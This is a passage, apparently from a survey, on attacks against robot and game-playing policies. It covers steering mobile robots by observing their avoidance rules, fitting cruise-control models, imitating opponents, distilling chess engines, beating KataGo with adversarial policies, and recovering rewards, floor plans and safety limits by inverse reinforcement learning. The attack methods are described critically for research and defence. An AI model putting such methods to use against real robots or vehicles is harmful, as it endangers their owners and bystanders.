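The 2019 paper assumes that the attacker's observations are noise-free and tests the attack only in simulation. The final version, *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots With Obstacle-Avoidance*, appeared in a robotics journal in 2022, according to Li's project page, *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots*. It allows for random measurement errors and adds experiments with physical robots. Li and colleagues also prove that the estimated goal approaches the true one as the recordings accumulate. They give the rate as $1/n$ for $n$ recorded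 points, but in their proof the variance shrinks at this rate, so the typical error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. An attacker therefore needs a hundred times as many points to make the error ten times smaller.

The physical robots were 17.5 centimetres wide and moved in an area of five by three metres. The attacker estimated a detection radius of 678 pixels from 200 recorded pairs of situation and reaction. The true radius was 600 pixels, so the estimate was about 8 centimetres too large, at about 1.08 millimetres per pixel. The estimated goal was also about 8 centimetres from the real one.

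The printed algorithm may explain why the radius came out too large. In it, the attacker approaches until the victim's measured change of heading is no longer zero. Noisy measurements are almost never exactly zero, so a real attacker has to set a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the attacker mistakes a random wobble for a reaction and overestimates the distance at which the victim saw it.

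The model of the avoidance rule was less precise. Li and colleagues report a "mean directional accuracy" of 0.91, which normally means that 91% of predicted changes have the right sign. The root mean square error was 160.1 pixels, or about 17 centimetres, which is almost exactly the width of the robot. The victim needed 0.8 seconds to travel that far at its top speed. Li and colleagues don't say what interval each prediction covered, so it is hard to judge how bad this error is. If the interval was a tenth of a second, the error was several times larger than any movement the victim could have made in that time. Neither version reports prediction errors for the simulated robots.

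In both physical runs that Li and colleagues describe, the model was still good enough for the attacker to drive the victim into a spot chosen in advance. In one of them, the attacker had to move during only 44% of the steps.

The attack was considerably easier in the laboratory, where ceiling cameras tracked a printed code on top of each robot. An attacker in a warehouse would have to estimate the victim's position from the side, with its own sensors, while moving.

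The simulated victims also had simple software. Some ran a potential field, in which the goal attracts the robot and each obstacle repels it. In the version Li and colleagues used, an obstacle at distance $\rho$ repels the robot with strength

$$k\left(\frac{1}{\rho}-\frac{1}{\rho_0}\right)\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

and has no effect beyond the distance $\rho_0$. An attacker who guessed this formula would have only two constants to find for the repulsion. The other victims used the dynamic window approach, a common method in the Robot Operating System (ROS). The robot considers a set of possible speeds and turning rates, simulates where each would take it, and gives each a score for its direction, its clearance from obstacles and its speed. The rule has more working parts, but again a person designed it and could write its scoring formula on one line.

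Li and colleagues assume that the victim robot's reaction depends only on its goal and on the current positions and velocities of the robot and the obstacle, and that the same situation always produces the same reaction. They argue that their method would extend to robots that predict how an obstacle will move if the attacker also records the obstacle's earlier positions, though this would take more computation. The method doesn't require the victim to follow a hand-designed rule, so it could in principle be tried on a trained policy. But a policy that works from camera images might react differently to a person, a box and another robot at the same distance. The attacker would learn how the victim reacts to this particular attacker, and the model might be wrong about other obstacles.

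### Cruise control in production cars

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has chosen and slows down to keep a gap from the car ahead. Manufacturers don't publish its control rules. Traffic researchers want to know them because they affect whether a line of such cars is *string stable*, meaning that a small change in speed shrinks as it passes from car to car. In a string unstable line the change can grow, and one driver's light braking may become a traffic jam further back.

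Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, estimated the rule in a luxury electric car from 2015. They drove it behind another car and recorded its speed, its gap to the car in front and the difference between the two speeds. They then adjusted a standard model of how one car follows another until it fitted the recordings, once for the smallest gap setting and once for the largest. The usual form of this model is

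$$\dot v = \alpha\,\big[V(s) - v\big] + \beta\,\Delta v$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ the gap and $\Delta v$ the speed of the car ahead minus its own. The function $V(s)$ gives the speed the car would like to have at that gap. The car accelerates if it is slower than that, and also if the car ahead is pulling away. Both fitted models were string unstable, although Gunter and colleagues found that lines of moderate length could still dampen some disturbances.

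Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, testing seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. This time they fitted a linear rule with a delay between a change ahead and the car's response. They found that all seven were string unstable.

A simple case shows how a few fitted constants can reveal this. Suppose the desired speed rises in a straight line with the gap, so that the car tries to stay $h$ seconds behind the one in front, and ignore the delay. The line of cars is then string stable only if

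$$h\,(\alpha + 2\beta) \ge 2$$

With invented values of $h = 1.5$, $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the left side is about 1.1, so the line of cars is unstable. If the first driver gently speeds up and slows down about every half-minute, each following car's speed varies about 8% more than that of the car ahead, and the tenth following car's speed varies more than twice as much as the first driver's. A delay usually makes the condition harder to meet.

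For one of the seven models, Gunter and colleagues also drove several identical cars in a line, and the line behaved as the fitted rule implied. This is better evidence for the rule than a close fit to the original recordings, which covered only single cars following a leader.

These cars are commercial products on public roads, while the victims in the other experiments were simulated or built for the laboratory. But cruise controllers of this generation were mostly designed by engineers rather than trained, and the models that imitate them have only a handful of constants. A linear rule can describe how a car follows another at a steady distance, but it doesn't cover emergency braking or a car cutting in from the next lane. It also depends on the car already knowing which vehicle to follow, and working that out from radar and camera signals is a large part of what the manufacturer sells.

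An outsider might not need to buy the car. Other vehicles can measure its speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead with their own sensors, and whoever drives in front of it controls what it has to react to. This resembles the approach of Li's robot, but a stranger can't easily tell whether the computer or the driver is in control unless the car always drives itself.

### Predicting a machine or replacing it

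Li's attacker and Gunter's research groups never worked out what commands the motors or the engine received. Their models predict the victim's next movement from its present situation, which is much easier to learn than a set of torques. Prediction also avoids compounding error, because whoever uses the model sees where the victim actually went before making the next prediction. If the model is wrong by 2 centimetres at every step, its prediction is still wrong by 2 centimetres after 100 steps. A copy that drives its own robot has to continue from wherever its last error took it. With the same error at each step and no correction, it will be about 20 centimetres off after 100 steps if the errors are independent, and 2 metres off if they all point the same way.

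A thief could still try to use a model that predicts the victim's motion as a replacement for its controller. On a robot under position control, the thief could send the victim's predicted position as the next target. With Li's model, however, that target would typically be off by the robot's own width, which is too large an error for a program meant to avoid obstacles. The fitted cruise-control rules would probably do better, since a linear rule is simple enough to run in a car and can keep a reasonable distance on an open road. But a competent engineer could write such a rule in an afternoon, without inheriting the instability.

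The pendulum controllers that Sajid and colleagues recovered come closest to working replacements. A candidate whose torque differs from the original's by no more than 1% of the torque range in every state would very likely balance the pendulum. But their attacker already knew the reward, the dynamics and the architecture, and could have trained a pendulum controller without observing anyone else's. The attacker needed the recordings only to learn which of the many possible solutions the owner had ended up with. That helps someone who wants to predict this particular machine, which is the motive Sajid and colleagues give for the attack.

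Observing a robot's motion can therefore be enough to sabotage it, at least if the robot is slow and has a simple avoidance rule. None of these experiments shows a competitor obtaining a useful product this way.

An owner can do little to prevent an attacker from predicting a robot's reactions. Encrypted control hides the signals between the sensors, controller and motors, but people can still see the machine move. Less predictable reactions would confuse an attacker, but also the pedestrians and drivers who rely on the robot to behave consistently. Interfering with data collection may be more practical. Li's attacker needed 200 recorded reactions, so it had to approach the same victim repeatedly. Li and colleagues assumed in 2019 that the victim could not detect the attack, though they acknowledge that a long stay near it could set off an alarm. A robot that noticed the same obstacle returning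 from different sides could stop and call its operator long before the attacker had enough data.

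## Copies of game opponents and chess engines

A model that predicts a machine's next move is also useful to someone playing against the machine. Researchers have copied an opponent's policy to beat it at simulated sports, and have copied chess engines on a very large scale. Others beat one of the strongest Go programs without copying it. The targets in all these cases were software.

### An attacker that forecasts its opponent

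In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) trained attackers for four games between two simulated bodies: a penalty kick (Kick And Defend), a runner against a blocker (You Shall Not Pass), and sumo wrestling between two humanoids or two four-legged "ants". The attacker controls the victim's opponent and tries to move in ways that make the victim make mistakes. It can't alter the victim's sensors or software.

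Both players act at the same moment, so the attacker can't see the victim's move before choosing its own. Bui and colleagues therefore train a copy of the victim, which they call an imitator, during the same games. Training repeats four steps:

1. The imitator receives the current state $s$ and predicts the victim's action, $\tilde a_V$.
2. The attacker's policy $\pi_A(a_A \mid s, \tilde a_V)$ receives the state and the prediction, and chooses an action.
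3. The victim acts, and the attacker records the state and the victim's real action.
4. After a batch of play, the attacker updates a classifier, the imitator and its own policy, and discards the recordings.

The attacker's policy learns by reinforcement learning, with its own reward minus the victim's as the score. The imitator learns with the usual GAIL objective, written $L_{\text{GAIL}}$ here, plus one extra term:

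$$\min_{\tilde\pi} \max_D \; L_{\text{GAIL}}(\tilde\pi, D) + V_A(\tilde\pi)$$

Here $\tilde\pi$ is the imitator, $D$ is the classifier, and $V_A(\tilde\pi)$ is the total reward the attacker would earn against the imitator. (Bui and colleagues print the minimum and maximum the other way round, which would penalise randomness. The signs here follow the original GAIL and Bui and colleagues' description of the extra term.) Early in training there are few recordings of the victim, so the imitator can learn little from the classifier. The extra term adds the assumption that the victim wants the attacker to lose. However, it also pushes the imitator to play better than the victim, although an attacker most wants to predict the victim's mistakes.

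The printed algorithm makes this term harder to understand, because only the victim's real action moves the game forward. The imitator can then affect the attacker's reward only through the predictions it supplies, and the term would favour predictions that mislead the attacker. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, any benefit from the term needs another explanation.

GAIL normally works from a fixed set of recordings, but here the recordings change as the attacker does. A sumo wrestler that meets a charging opponent reveals one part of its policy. If the attacker then learns to kneel, the victim ends up in states that the imitator has hardly seen. Bui and colleagues prove that the imitator's shortfall on its training objective is at most proportional to

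$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_A(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_A^*(\cdot \mid s)\big)}$$

where $\pi_A$ is the attacker it trained with, $\pi_A^*$ is the final attacker, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much their choices differ. The imitator therefore settles down if the attacker does. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, however, the fraction is 10,000, so the bound is informative only when the two attackers are almost identical.

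### What the imitator added

The table gives the percentage of games that each attacker won or drew against the original victim, over 1,000 games. The two attackers without an imitator use methods from 2020 and 2021.

| Game | Ordinary opponent | 2020 method | 2021 method | Imitator | Imitator with extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick And Defend | 29 | 49 | 80 | 86 | 90 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 | 56 | 68 | 58 | 67 |
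| Sumo Humans | 7 | 61 | 77 | 88 | 87 |
| Sumo Ants | 56 | 41 | 81 | 81 | 80 |

The imitator helped in two of the four games. The gain in Sumo Humans is larger than it appears in the table, because the share of outright wins rose from 36% with the 2021 method to 73% with a plain imitator. In Sumo Ants, all the trained attackers mostly played for a draw. With a thousand games, the sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points, but this doesn't include variation between training runs.

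Bui and colleagues also tested the attackers after removing the victim from their observations. In Sumo Ants, the 2021 attacker fell from 81% to 64%, while the attackers with an imitator hardly changed. The imitator still saw the victim, so its predictions must have given those attackers useful information. The Kick And Defend results are less trustworthy. All ten percentages for that game, including those for wins alone, are identical whether or not the victim was hidden, even for the ordinary opponent. Either hiding the victim had no effect, or someone copied the results from one condition to the other.

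This attacker has much better information than a real wrestler would have. The simulator gives it the full state, both players' rewards and the victim's actual motor commands. An attacker facing a physical robot would have to infer those commands from the robot's motion. The simulated attacker also plays 35 million steps against the victim, which would take about eight days of continuous fighting at 50 decisions a second.

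The owner can also use the attack to retrain the victim. Bui and colleagues retrained each victim for 10 million steps against a mixture of the new attacker and the ordinary opponent. Against the attacker with the extra term, the victim's share of games won or drawn rose from 11% to 92% in Kick And Defend, from 33% to 88% in You Shall Not Pass, and from 28% to 91% in Sumo Humans, and stayed at 97% in Sumo Ants. The retrained victims also did better against the ordinary opponent in every game except Sumo Ants, where their share fell from 61% to 55%. But these attackers had learned to beat the old victim, so a new attacker trained against the retrained victim would have been a harder test.

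### A chess engine without its search

Chess engines such as Stockfish choose moves by searching through huge numbers of possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to approximate Stockfish's evaluations without searching.

The dataset contained about 530 million positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning for every legal move in each position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

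The largest network has 270 million parameters. Given a position and a move, it predicts which of 128 equal bands between 0% and 100% contains Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. To play, it evaluates every legal move once and chooses the one with the highest expected value.

In fast games against people on Lichess, this network reached an Elo rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, whereas the version of Stockfish that supplied the estimates reached 2713. On the Elo scale, a player rated $d$ points below an opponent can expect to score

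$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. For a gap of 414, that is about 8%. The copy would beat nearly all human players and lose heavily to its teacher.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind. It points out that the evidence from games against people comes almost entirely from fast online play, and that nobody has evaluated these networks at classical time controls.

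The copy's ratings also reflect some help from Stockfish, the engine it imitated, in won positions. The copy often couldn't finish a won game because it rated several moves as equally good and alternated between plans. When it estimated a winning chance above 99% for each of its five best moves, Ruoss and colleagues checked this with Stockfish and let Stockfish choose among them.

### Moves or evaluations

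A rival watching a closed chess program would usually see only the moves it plays. To test how much is lost by seeing only the moves, Ruoss and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 9 million parameters, on three targets.

| What the copy learns to predict | Puzzles solved | Positions where it picks Stockfish's move |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's evaluation of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| Stockfish's evaluation of each position | 77.5% | 58.5% |
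| Stockfish's best move (behavioural cloning) | 65.7% | 56.7% |

Cloning was clearly worst at puzzles, which require a whole sequence of correct moves. Its behavioural match was much closer to the others'. (Even a perfect chess player wouldn't reach 100% on that measure, since several moves can be equally good.)

Much of the advantage of training on move evaluations came from having more data. Each position supplies about 29 evaluations but only one best move, and a further test with equal numbers of examples largely confirmed that this difference mattered most. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that cloning also suffers because the copy never learns how the other moves compare.

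An attacker who sees only moves would therefore need many more games. If the victim makes 40 moves per game, 530 million examples require about 13 million games. At ten minutes per game, playing them one at a time would take 250 years, but a service that plays a thousand at once would take three months. The owner of a popular chess service could hardly prevent players from sharing their games.

Stockfish is free and its code is public, so nobody had to steal it. Ruoss and colleagues were doing open research, could query it on any position, and received far more detailed answers than a rival normally would. Their result is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on what an attacker could have achieved in 2024 with this method and this much data.

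Copying a chess engine illustrates why Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning requires a model that can represent the victim exactly. A network that evaluates each move once probably can't represent a deep search, in which case more data alone wouldn't close the gap between the copy and the engine. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models would close it either.

### Stronger copies since 2024

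By 2025 others were using the same approach as a research tool. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained a network with Stockfish 17 as its teacher to study how such networks handle unfamiliar positions.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, obtained a stronger copy from a different engine, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by playing against itself. The copy learns to predict what share of its search Leela spends on each move, as well as the result of the game. Each example therefore contains information about the second- and third-best moves, which plain cloning discards.

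The copy has 191 million parameters. Its rating was 2374 when it played its first-choice move and 2466 when it evaluated the position after every legal move. The network from Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2299 on the same scale and used about 56 times as much computation per move as the first-choice version. Part of the improvement came from a design that adapts to how chess pieces move, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

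These ratings depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) measured Ruoss and colleagues' networks by their results against Stockfish and rated the 270-million-parameter network at 2505 and the 136-million-parameter one at 2584. In the original tests, the larger network was stronger. Full engines have ratings on yet another scale. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026, but these ratings are not directly comparable with the copy's 2895 on Lichess.

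A thief can also add search to a copied network, because search algorithms for chess are public. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, an earlier Leela network was rated 2292 when it played its first choice and 2858 with 400 steps of search. When Monroe and colleagues put their copy into the full Leela engine, the engine gained more than 100 points over a version with an older network. Leela then won several online tournaments whose entrants included Stockfish. The ratings of networks without search therefore understate how well an engine built from a copied network could play.

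Another option is to keep training the copy. Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search engine has two weaknesses when the copy plays without search. The engine's exploration counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search, and the copy reaches positions that its stronger teacher would have avoided, which is the usual cause of compounding error. They therefore trained the released Leela copy through self-play for about two thousand steps, with a penalty for dropping moves that the original copy had considered promising.

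The copy's share of puzzles solved rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points in play. Self-play can improve a copy without further access to the victim, but the improvement in this experiment was small.

### Beating KataGo without a copy

A saboteur may not need a copy if they can practise against the victim or something like it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could query its network for its outputs on any position, but did not use its parameters. Anyone could have had this access, because KataGo runs on a home computer.

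The attacker started as a random network and trained by playing against KataGo. When planning a move, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's reply, whereas Bui's attacker needed an imitator to predict its victim's moves. Wang and colleagues considered training an imitator from scratch instead, but expected it to need even more play than the tens of millions of steps in Bui's experiments.

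Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then blocked that trick and trained a second attacker, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a superhuman setting, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million. Both attackers lost to human amateurs.

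The second attacker did much worse against two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. When planning its moves, it still predicted replies as if it were playing KataGo. Secrecy would therefore have protected those two programs well against this automated attack.

It gave less protection against a person who understood the trick. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied records of the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo program that strangers were running on a public server, and also beat Leela Zero. Other players have since used the trick against several programs, including FineArt, a closed-source program owned by the Chinese company Tencent.

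Keeping a policy secret prevents an attacker from searching it directly for weaknesses, but the attacker can search a public system instead. This worked in Go because programs from different developers had learned the game in similar ways and shared a blind spot. A policy with unusual training might not have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues also found that an attack on the latest KataGo did not work well on a much earlier version. An owner can't know in advance which public system, if any, shares the secret policy's faults.

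KataGo also remained vulnerable after its developers trained it against the known weakness. They began to include ring positions in its training in December 2022, and the existing attacker soon won almost no games against new versions playing with a little search. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against an updated KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes another attacker, which used a different trick to win 91% of games against a KataGo network from the end of 2023 that examined 512 positions per move. The retrained victims in Bui's games may also be vulnerable, because they weren't tested against an attacker trained against them.

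### Why these results are hard to repeat on a robot

Chess engines are unusually easy to copy. Almost the whole game state is visible on the board, and the notation that Ruoss and colleagues used has only 1,968 possible moves, so a copy can match the victim's choice exactly. The rules provide a perfect simulator. An attacker can also query an engine about any legal position, and about thousands of positions at once.

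An outsider watching a robot cannot see its commands or all of its sensor readings, and the commands usually vary continuously. Examples also take much longer to collect than in chess. If an arm needed ten seconds for each attempt at a task, ten million attempts would take more than three years of nonstop operation. The attacker might collect more than 500 million readings in that time, but successive readings from one movement are much more alike than positions from different chess games.

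Bui's simulated wrestlers also have continuous commands, and their attacker still benefited from copying. But the attacker received every state and command from the simulator, and its copy only had to predict one step ahead, not keep a body upright.

The Go attack may be easier to apply to robots than chess copying, because the attacker needs a machine to practise against, which anyone can get by buying the robot, rather than millions of labelled examples. However, practice would be slow and could break the robot, and the KataGo attackers needed a very large number of games.

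## Recovering the reward behind a policy

A robot's reward is usually private, unlike the reward in chess or Go, where the rules define what counts as a win. Someone who works it out by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could train a new policy on it, for a robot with different joints or for a variant of the task that the owner's policy can't handle.

An attacker may also want the reward itself rather than a copy of the policy. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, give the example of forest rangers who patrol to monitor wildlife. The reward for visiting each place depends on the animals there, so poachers who watch enough patrols could work out where to hunt.

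### From choices to a reward

An attacker who wants to infer a reward needs some assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. The most common one is the maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. If every action has a certain outcome, the model gives a trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$ the probability

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}}$$

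Trajectories with higher reward are more likely, and those with equal reward are equally likely. Suppose an arm can reach a cup by a left-hand path with reward 3 or a right-hand path with reward 2. The left path is then $e^{3-2}$, or about 2.7, times as likely, so the arm takes it 73% of the time. An attacker can reverse this calculation to estimate the difference in reward from recordings. If the arm takes the left path in 73 of 100 recordings, the difference is $\log(73/27) \approx 1$.

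The arm's worse choices help the attacker infer how much better left is. If the arm always went left, the attacker would learn only that left is better.

For a realistic task, the attacker usually writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the robot's distance from a cup and the torque it uses. They guess the weights, compute how a policy that maximizes this reward would behave, and compare that behaviour with recordings of the victim. If the victim uses less torque than the computed policy, the attacker increases the penalty for torque and tries again.

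Where actions have uncertain outcomes, the formula above would treat good luck as a good choice. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Chirra and colleagues describe as the most prominent method, avoids this by modelling each action:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

Here the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ includes a bonus for randomness later on.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

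An attacker can't fully determine the reward from recordings in one environment, however many there are. If every action earned nothing, every policy would be optimal, so a reward of zero is consistent with anything a perfect optimiser does. Doubling all the rewards also leaves the best policy unchanged. The maximum-entropy model rules out both the zero reward and the doubled rewards when the victim's choices are neither uniform nor deterministic, provided the attacker knows how random the victim is for a given scale of reward.

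It can't rule out *potential shaping*. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. When the rewards along a trajectory are added up with discounting, the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ from each step cancels the $-\Phi(s)$ from the next. Over an endless trajectory with bounded $\Phi$, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Every policy that starts in $s_0$ gains or loses this same amount, so their ranking stays the same, and so does the maximum-entropy policy.

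Suppose an arm has just two states, away from the cup and at the cup. It can wait or reach when away, and hold or retreat when at the cup. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and set $\Phi$ to 0 when away and 20 at the cup.

| State and command | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Away, wait | 0 | 0 |
| Away, reach | 1 | 19 |
| At the cup, hold | 1 | −1 |
| At the cup, retreat | 0 | −20 |

With the original reward, reaching the cup and then holding it forever earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. With the shaped reward, it earns $19 - 0.9 - 0.81 - \dots = 10$. Both rewards produce an arm that reaches for the cup and holds it, but someone who read the second column would conclude that the owner wanted the arm to reach the cup and disliked it staying there.

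The difference matters once the attacker retrains. With a discount factor of 0.99, the original reward still produces an arm that holds the cup. Under the shaped reward, reaching the cup and holding it now earns $19 - 99 = -80$, and repeatedly reaching and retreating also earns a negative return, so the best policy is never to touch the cup.

A different robot can cause a similar failure. For example, an arm might miss half its reaches but always retreat successfully. If the attacker stored the shaped reward as a table of states and commands, a missed reach still earns 19. The best policy is then to reach, retreat and reach again to collect more reward. Defining the reward by the state the arm actually arrives in fixes this, because a missed reach then earns nothing and the shaping terms cancel again.

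The attacker could rule out the shaped reward by watching other policies that the owner had trained on the same reward, either with a discount factor of 0.99 or for the arm that misses, because those arms would hold the cup. But the attacker would need several policies that share a reward, and would have to know how they differ. A company that trains several models of arm for the same task might supply such evidence. Someone who films a single robot won't get it, and has to choose among the remaining rewards by assumption, for example by preferring the simplest.

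### Rewards behind "private" policies

An owner might hope to hide the reward by adding noise during training. The usual standard for such methods is *differential privacy*. Applied to rewards, it requires that for any two similar rewards $r$ and $r'$, and any set $S$ of policies that training might produce,

$$\Pr[M(r) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[M(r') \in S] + \delta$$

where $M$ is the training procedure and $\delta$ a tiny allowance for failure. The number $\epsilon$ is the privacy budget. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, apart from $\delta$, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one reward than under the other. At $\epsilon = 10$ the factor is about 22,000, which guarantees very little.

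Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, tested whether this protects the reward from IRL. They used 24 maps of FrozenLake, a simulated grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes and doesn't always move in the direction it chooses. Half the maps had 25 squares and half had 100. They trained policies with eight private algorithms, based on DQN, PPO and value iteration (which computes the value of every state directly), at eight privacy budgets from 0.1 to 10. They also trained policies without privacy, and repeated each experiment ten times.

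Prakash and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the environment and the whole policy, far more than an observer would know. The attack searches for a reward under which the victim's actions beat the alternatives by a large margin, favouring rewards with a small sum of absolute values. They compared the recovered reward with the true one in four ways. Three were distances between the rescaled rewards: the sum of the absolute differences, the square root of the sum of squared differences, and the largest absolute difference. The fourth was the number of grid squares where the reward's sign had changed.

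Prakash and colleagues found that a smaller privacy budget did not tend to make the recovered reward less accurate, as it should have if privacy training protected the reward. This held for every measure, every algorithm and both map sizes. The recovered rewards were also about as accurate as those from policies trained without privacy. They conclude that a privacy guarantee for the policy doesn't extend to the reward.

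The mismatch comes partly from the definition of differential privacy. It hides which of two neighbouring rewards the owner used, where neighbours may differ by at most 1 in total. It doesn't guarantee that the goal's location stays hidden, and a policy that reliably walks to the goal almost inevitably reveals it.

However, an unchanging distance doesn't show that the attack worked, because it could have worked equally badly at every budget. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the noise in each value-iteration update had a standard deviation of about 2,080, compared with 0.21 at $\epsilon = 10$. Unless the rewards were very large, a policy trained at $\epsilon = 0.1$ should have been close to random and contained little information to recover. An attack on random policies would have given a baseline. Prakash and colleagues do show recovered maps in which an obstacle or a valuable block of squares is easy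 to recognise, so the attack recovered something in those cases. In one of their four examples, though, the centre of the map was recovered poorly.

Their repeated runs are also puzzling. In most cases, the reward recovered for each square had a variance of about $10^{-19}$ between runs, which is practically zero, although each run should have had its own noise. They fixed a random seed for reproducibility, and the runs may have shared it. If they didn't, the noise must have had almost no effect on the attack's answer.

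The distance measures can also make a successful attack look like a poor one. In the cup example, the original and shaped rewards, treated as lists of four numbers and rescaled, are about 1.04 apart on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (opposite). An attacker who recovered the shaped reward would therefore appear to have done badly, even though that reward ranks every policy correctly. Chirra and colleagues object to such distances for this reason and prefer to check whether the recovered reward ranks policies correctly.

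### Inferring where a robot trained

IRL assumes that the attacker knows how the environment works and wants to recover the reward. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies the reverse case, in which the attacker knows the reward, can query the policy, and wants to learn about the environment in which the owner trained it. With a household robot, the attacker might learn the floor plan of someone's home.

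A policy trained on one map kept following the same detour after all the obstacles were removed, because it had memorised the map. To exploit this, the attacker starts with random floor plans that satisfy common-sense rules, such as walls one square thick and no sealed rooms. For each plan, the attacker trains a policy and counts how often its actions match the victim's. A genetic algorithm keeps the plans with the most matches, creates new ones by combining parts of two good plans and flipping a few squares at random, and repeats the process.

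Pan and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated floor plans of seven by seven squares, in which the agent sensed the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. The table shows the average share of squares that each search got right.

| Search method | DQN victim | Policy-gradient victim |
|---|---|---|
| Random plans | 61.31% | 68.55% |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.63% | 71.42% |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.55% | 95.83% |

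In the best result, the attacker got about two of the 49 squares wrong. But that attacker could see the probability the victim gave to each action. With the DQN victim, the attacker saw only the chosen action and got about five squares wrong, so that result is the better guide to what someone could learn by querying a robot.

In a second set of experiments, the attacker had to pick the victim's training condition from a list. The victims were simulated walking robots, with variations such as a heavy torso or slippery joints, and a simulated racing car on roads with different amounts of grip. The attacker trained several policies under each condition, measured how well each one did under all the conditions, and fitted a classifier to these scores.

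| Task | Possible conditions | Correct identifications | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 6 | 81.3% | 17% |
| Half Cheetah | 6 | 82.3% | 17% |
| Bipedal Walker | 9 | 88.9% | 11% |
| TORCS (racing car) | 5 | 94.3% | 20% |

This attack requires running the victim's policy in simulators of every condition on the list. A good copy might serve as well as the original for this, so an attacker could extract the policy first and examine it later. In their survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning, Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) present genetic-algorithm searches like this one and IRL as the representative privacy attacks.

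The attack depends on the policy having memorised its training environment. Pan and colleagues expect policies that work in many environments to reveal much less, though they didn't test this. A vacuum cleaner trained on thousands of homes has no single floor plan for its policy to leak. One that keeps adapting to its owner's home might leak that home's floor plan, but an attacker who could query it would probably find it easier to steal a stored map.

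### Learning a limit from safe driving

Fan and colleagues attack simulated cars and drones with a method related to IRL that infers a safety limit instead of a reward. The attacker already knows the task's reward, which removes much of the ambiguity. If a car could earn more reward by driving faster but never does, something other than the reward must be limiting its speed.

The attacker trains a policy for the task and compares the states it visits with those in recordings of safe driving. A network learns to give high scores to the policy's states and low scores to the recorded ones. The attacker then adds the score to the task as a penalty, trains the policy further, and repeats the comparison. The final scores are a guess at which states a safe driver avoids, because the attacker never learns which states the rules actually forbid.

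This guess might only have measured how unusual a state is. To check, Fan and colleagues replaced it with three such measures computed from the recordings alone. The learned limit caused more violations than the best of them in 9 of 12 comparisons. They also retrained the network after shuffling the labels on its examples. The shuffled versions did less damage on all four tasks they tried, in a test that gave the attacker extra access to the victim.

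The physical test used a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The attack made the robot leave the track in 17 of 19 drives, while random changes of the same size never did so in five drives. The attack altered the robot's processed camera data, so an attacker would first have to break into the robot's software.

The attack was usually as damaging when Fan and colleagues used recordings of a different policy for the same task as when they used the victim's own. In one task it worked only with another policy's recordings, because inference from the victim's recordings had failed. Adding noise or random driving to the recordings was an unreliable defence and sometimes made the attack many times more damaging. Training the victim to respond less to small changes in its input reduced the violations but could also halve its reward.

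### Deceptive policies

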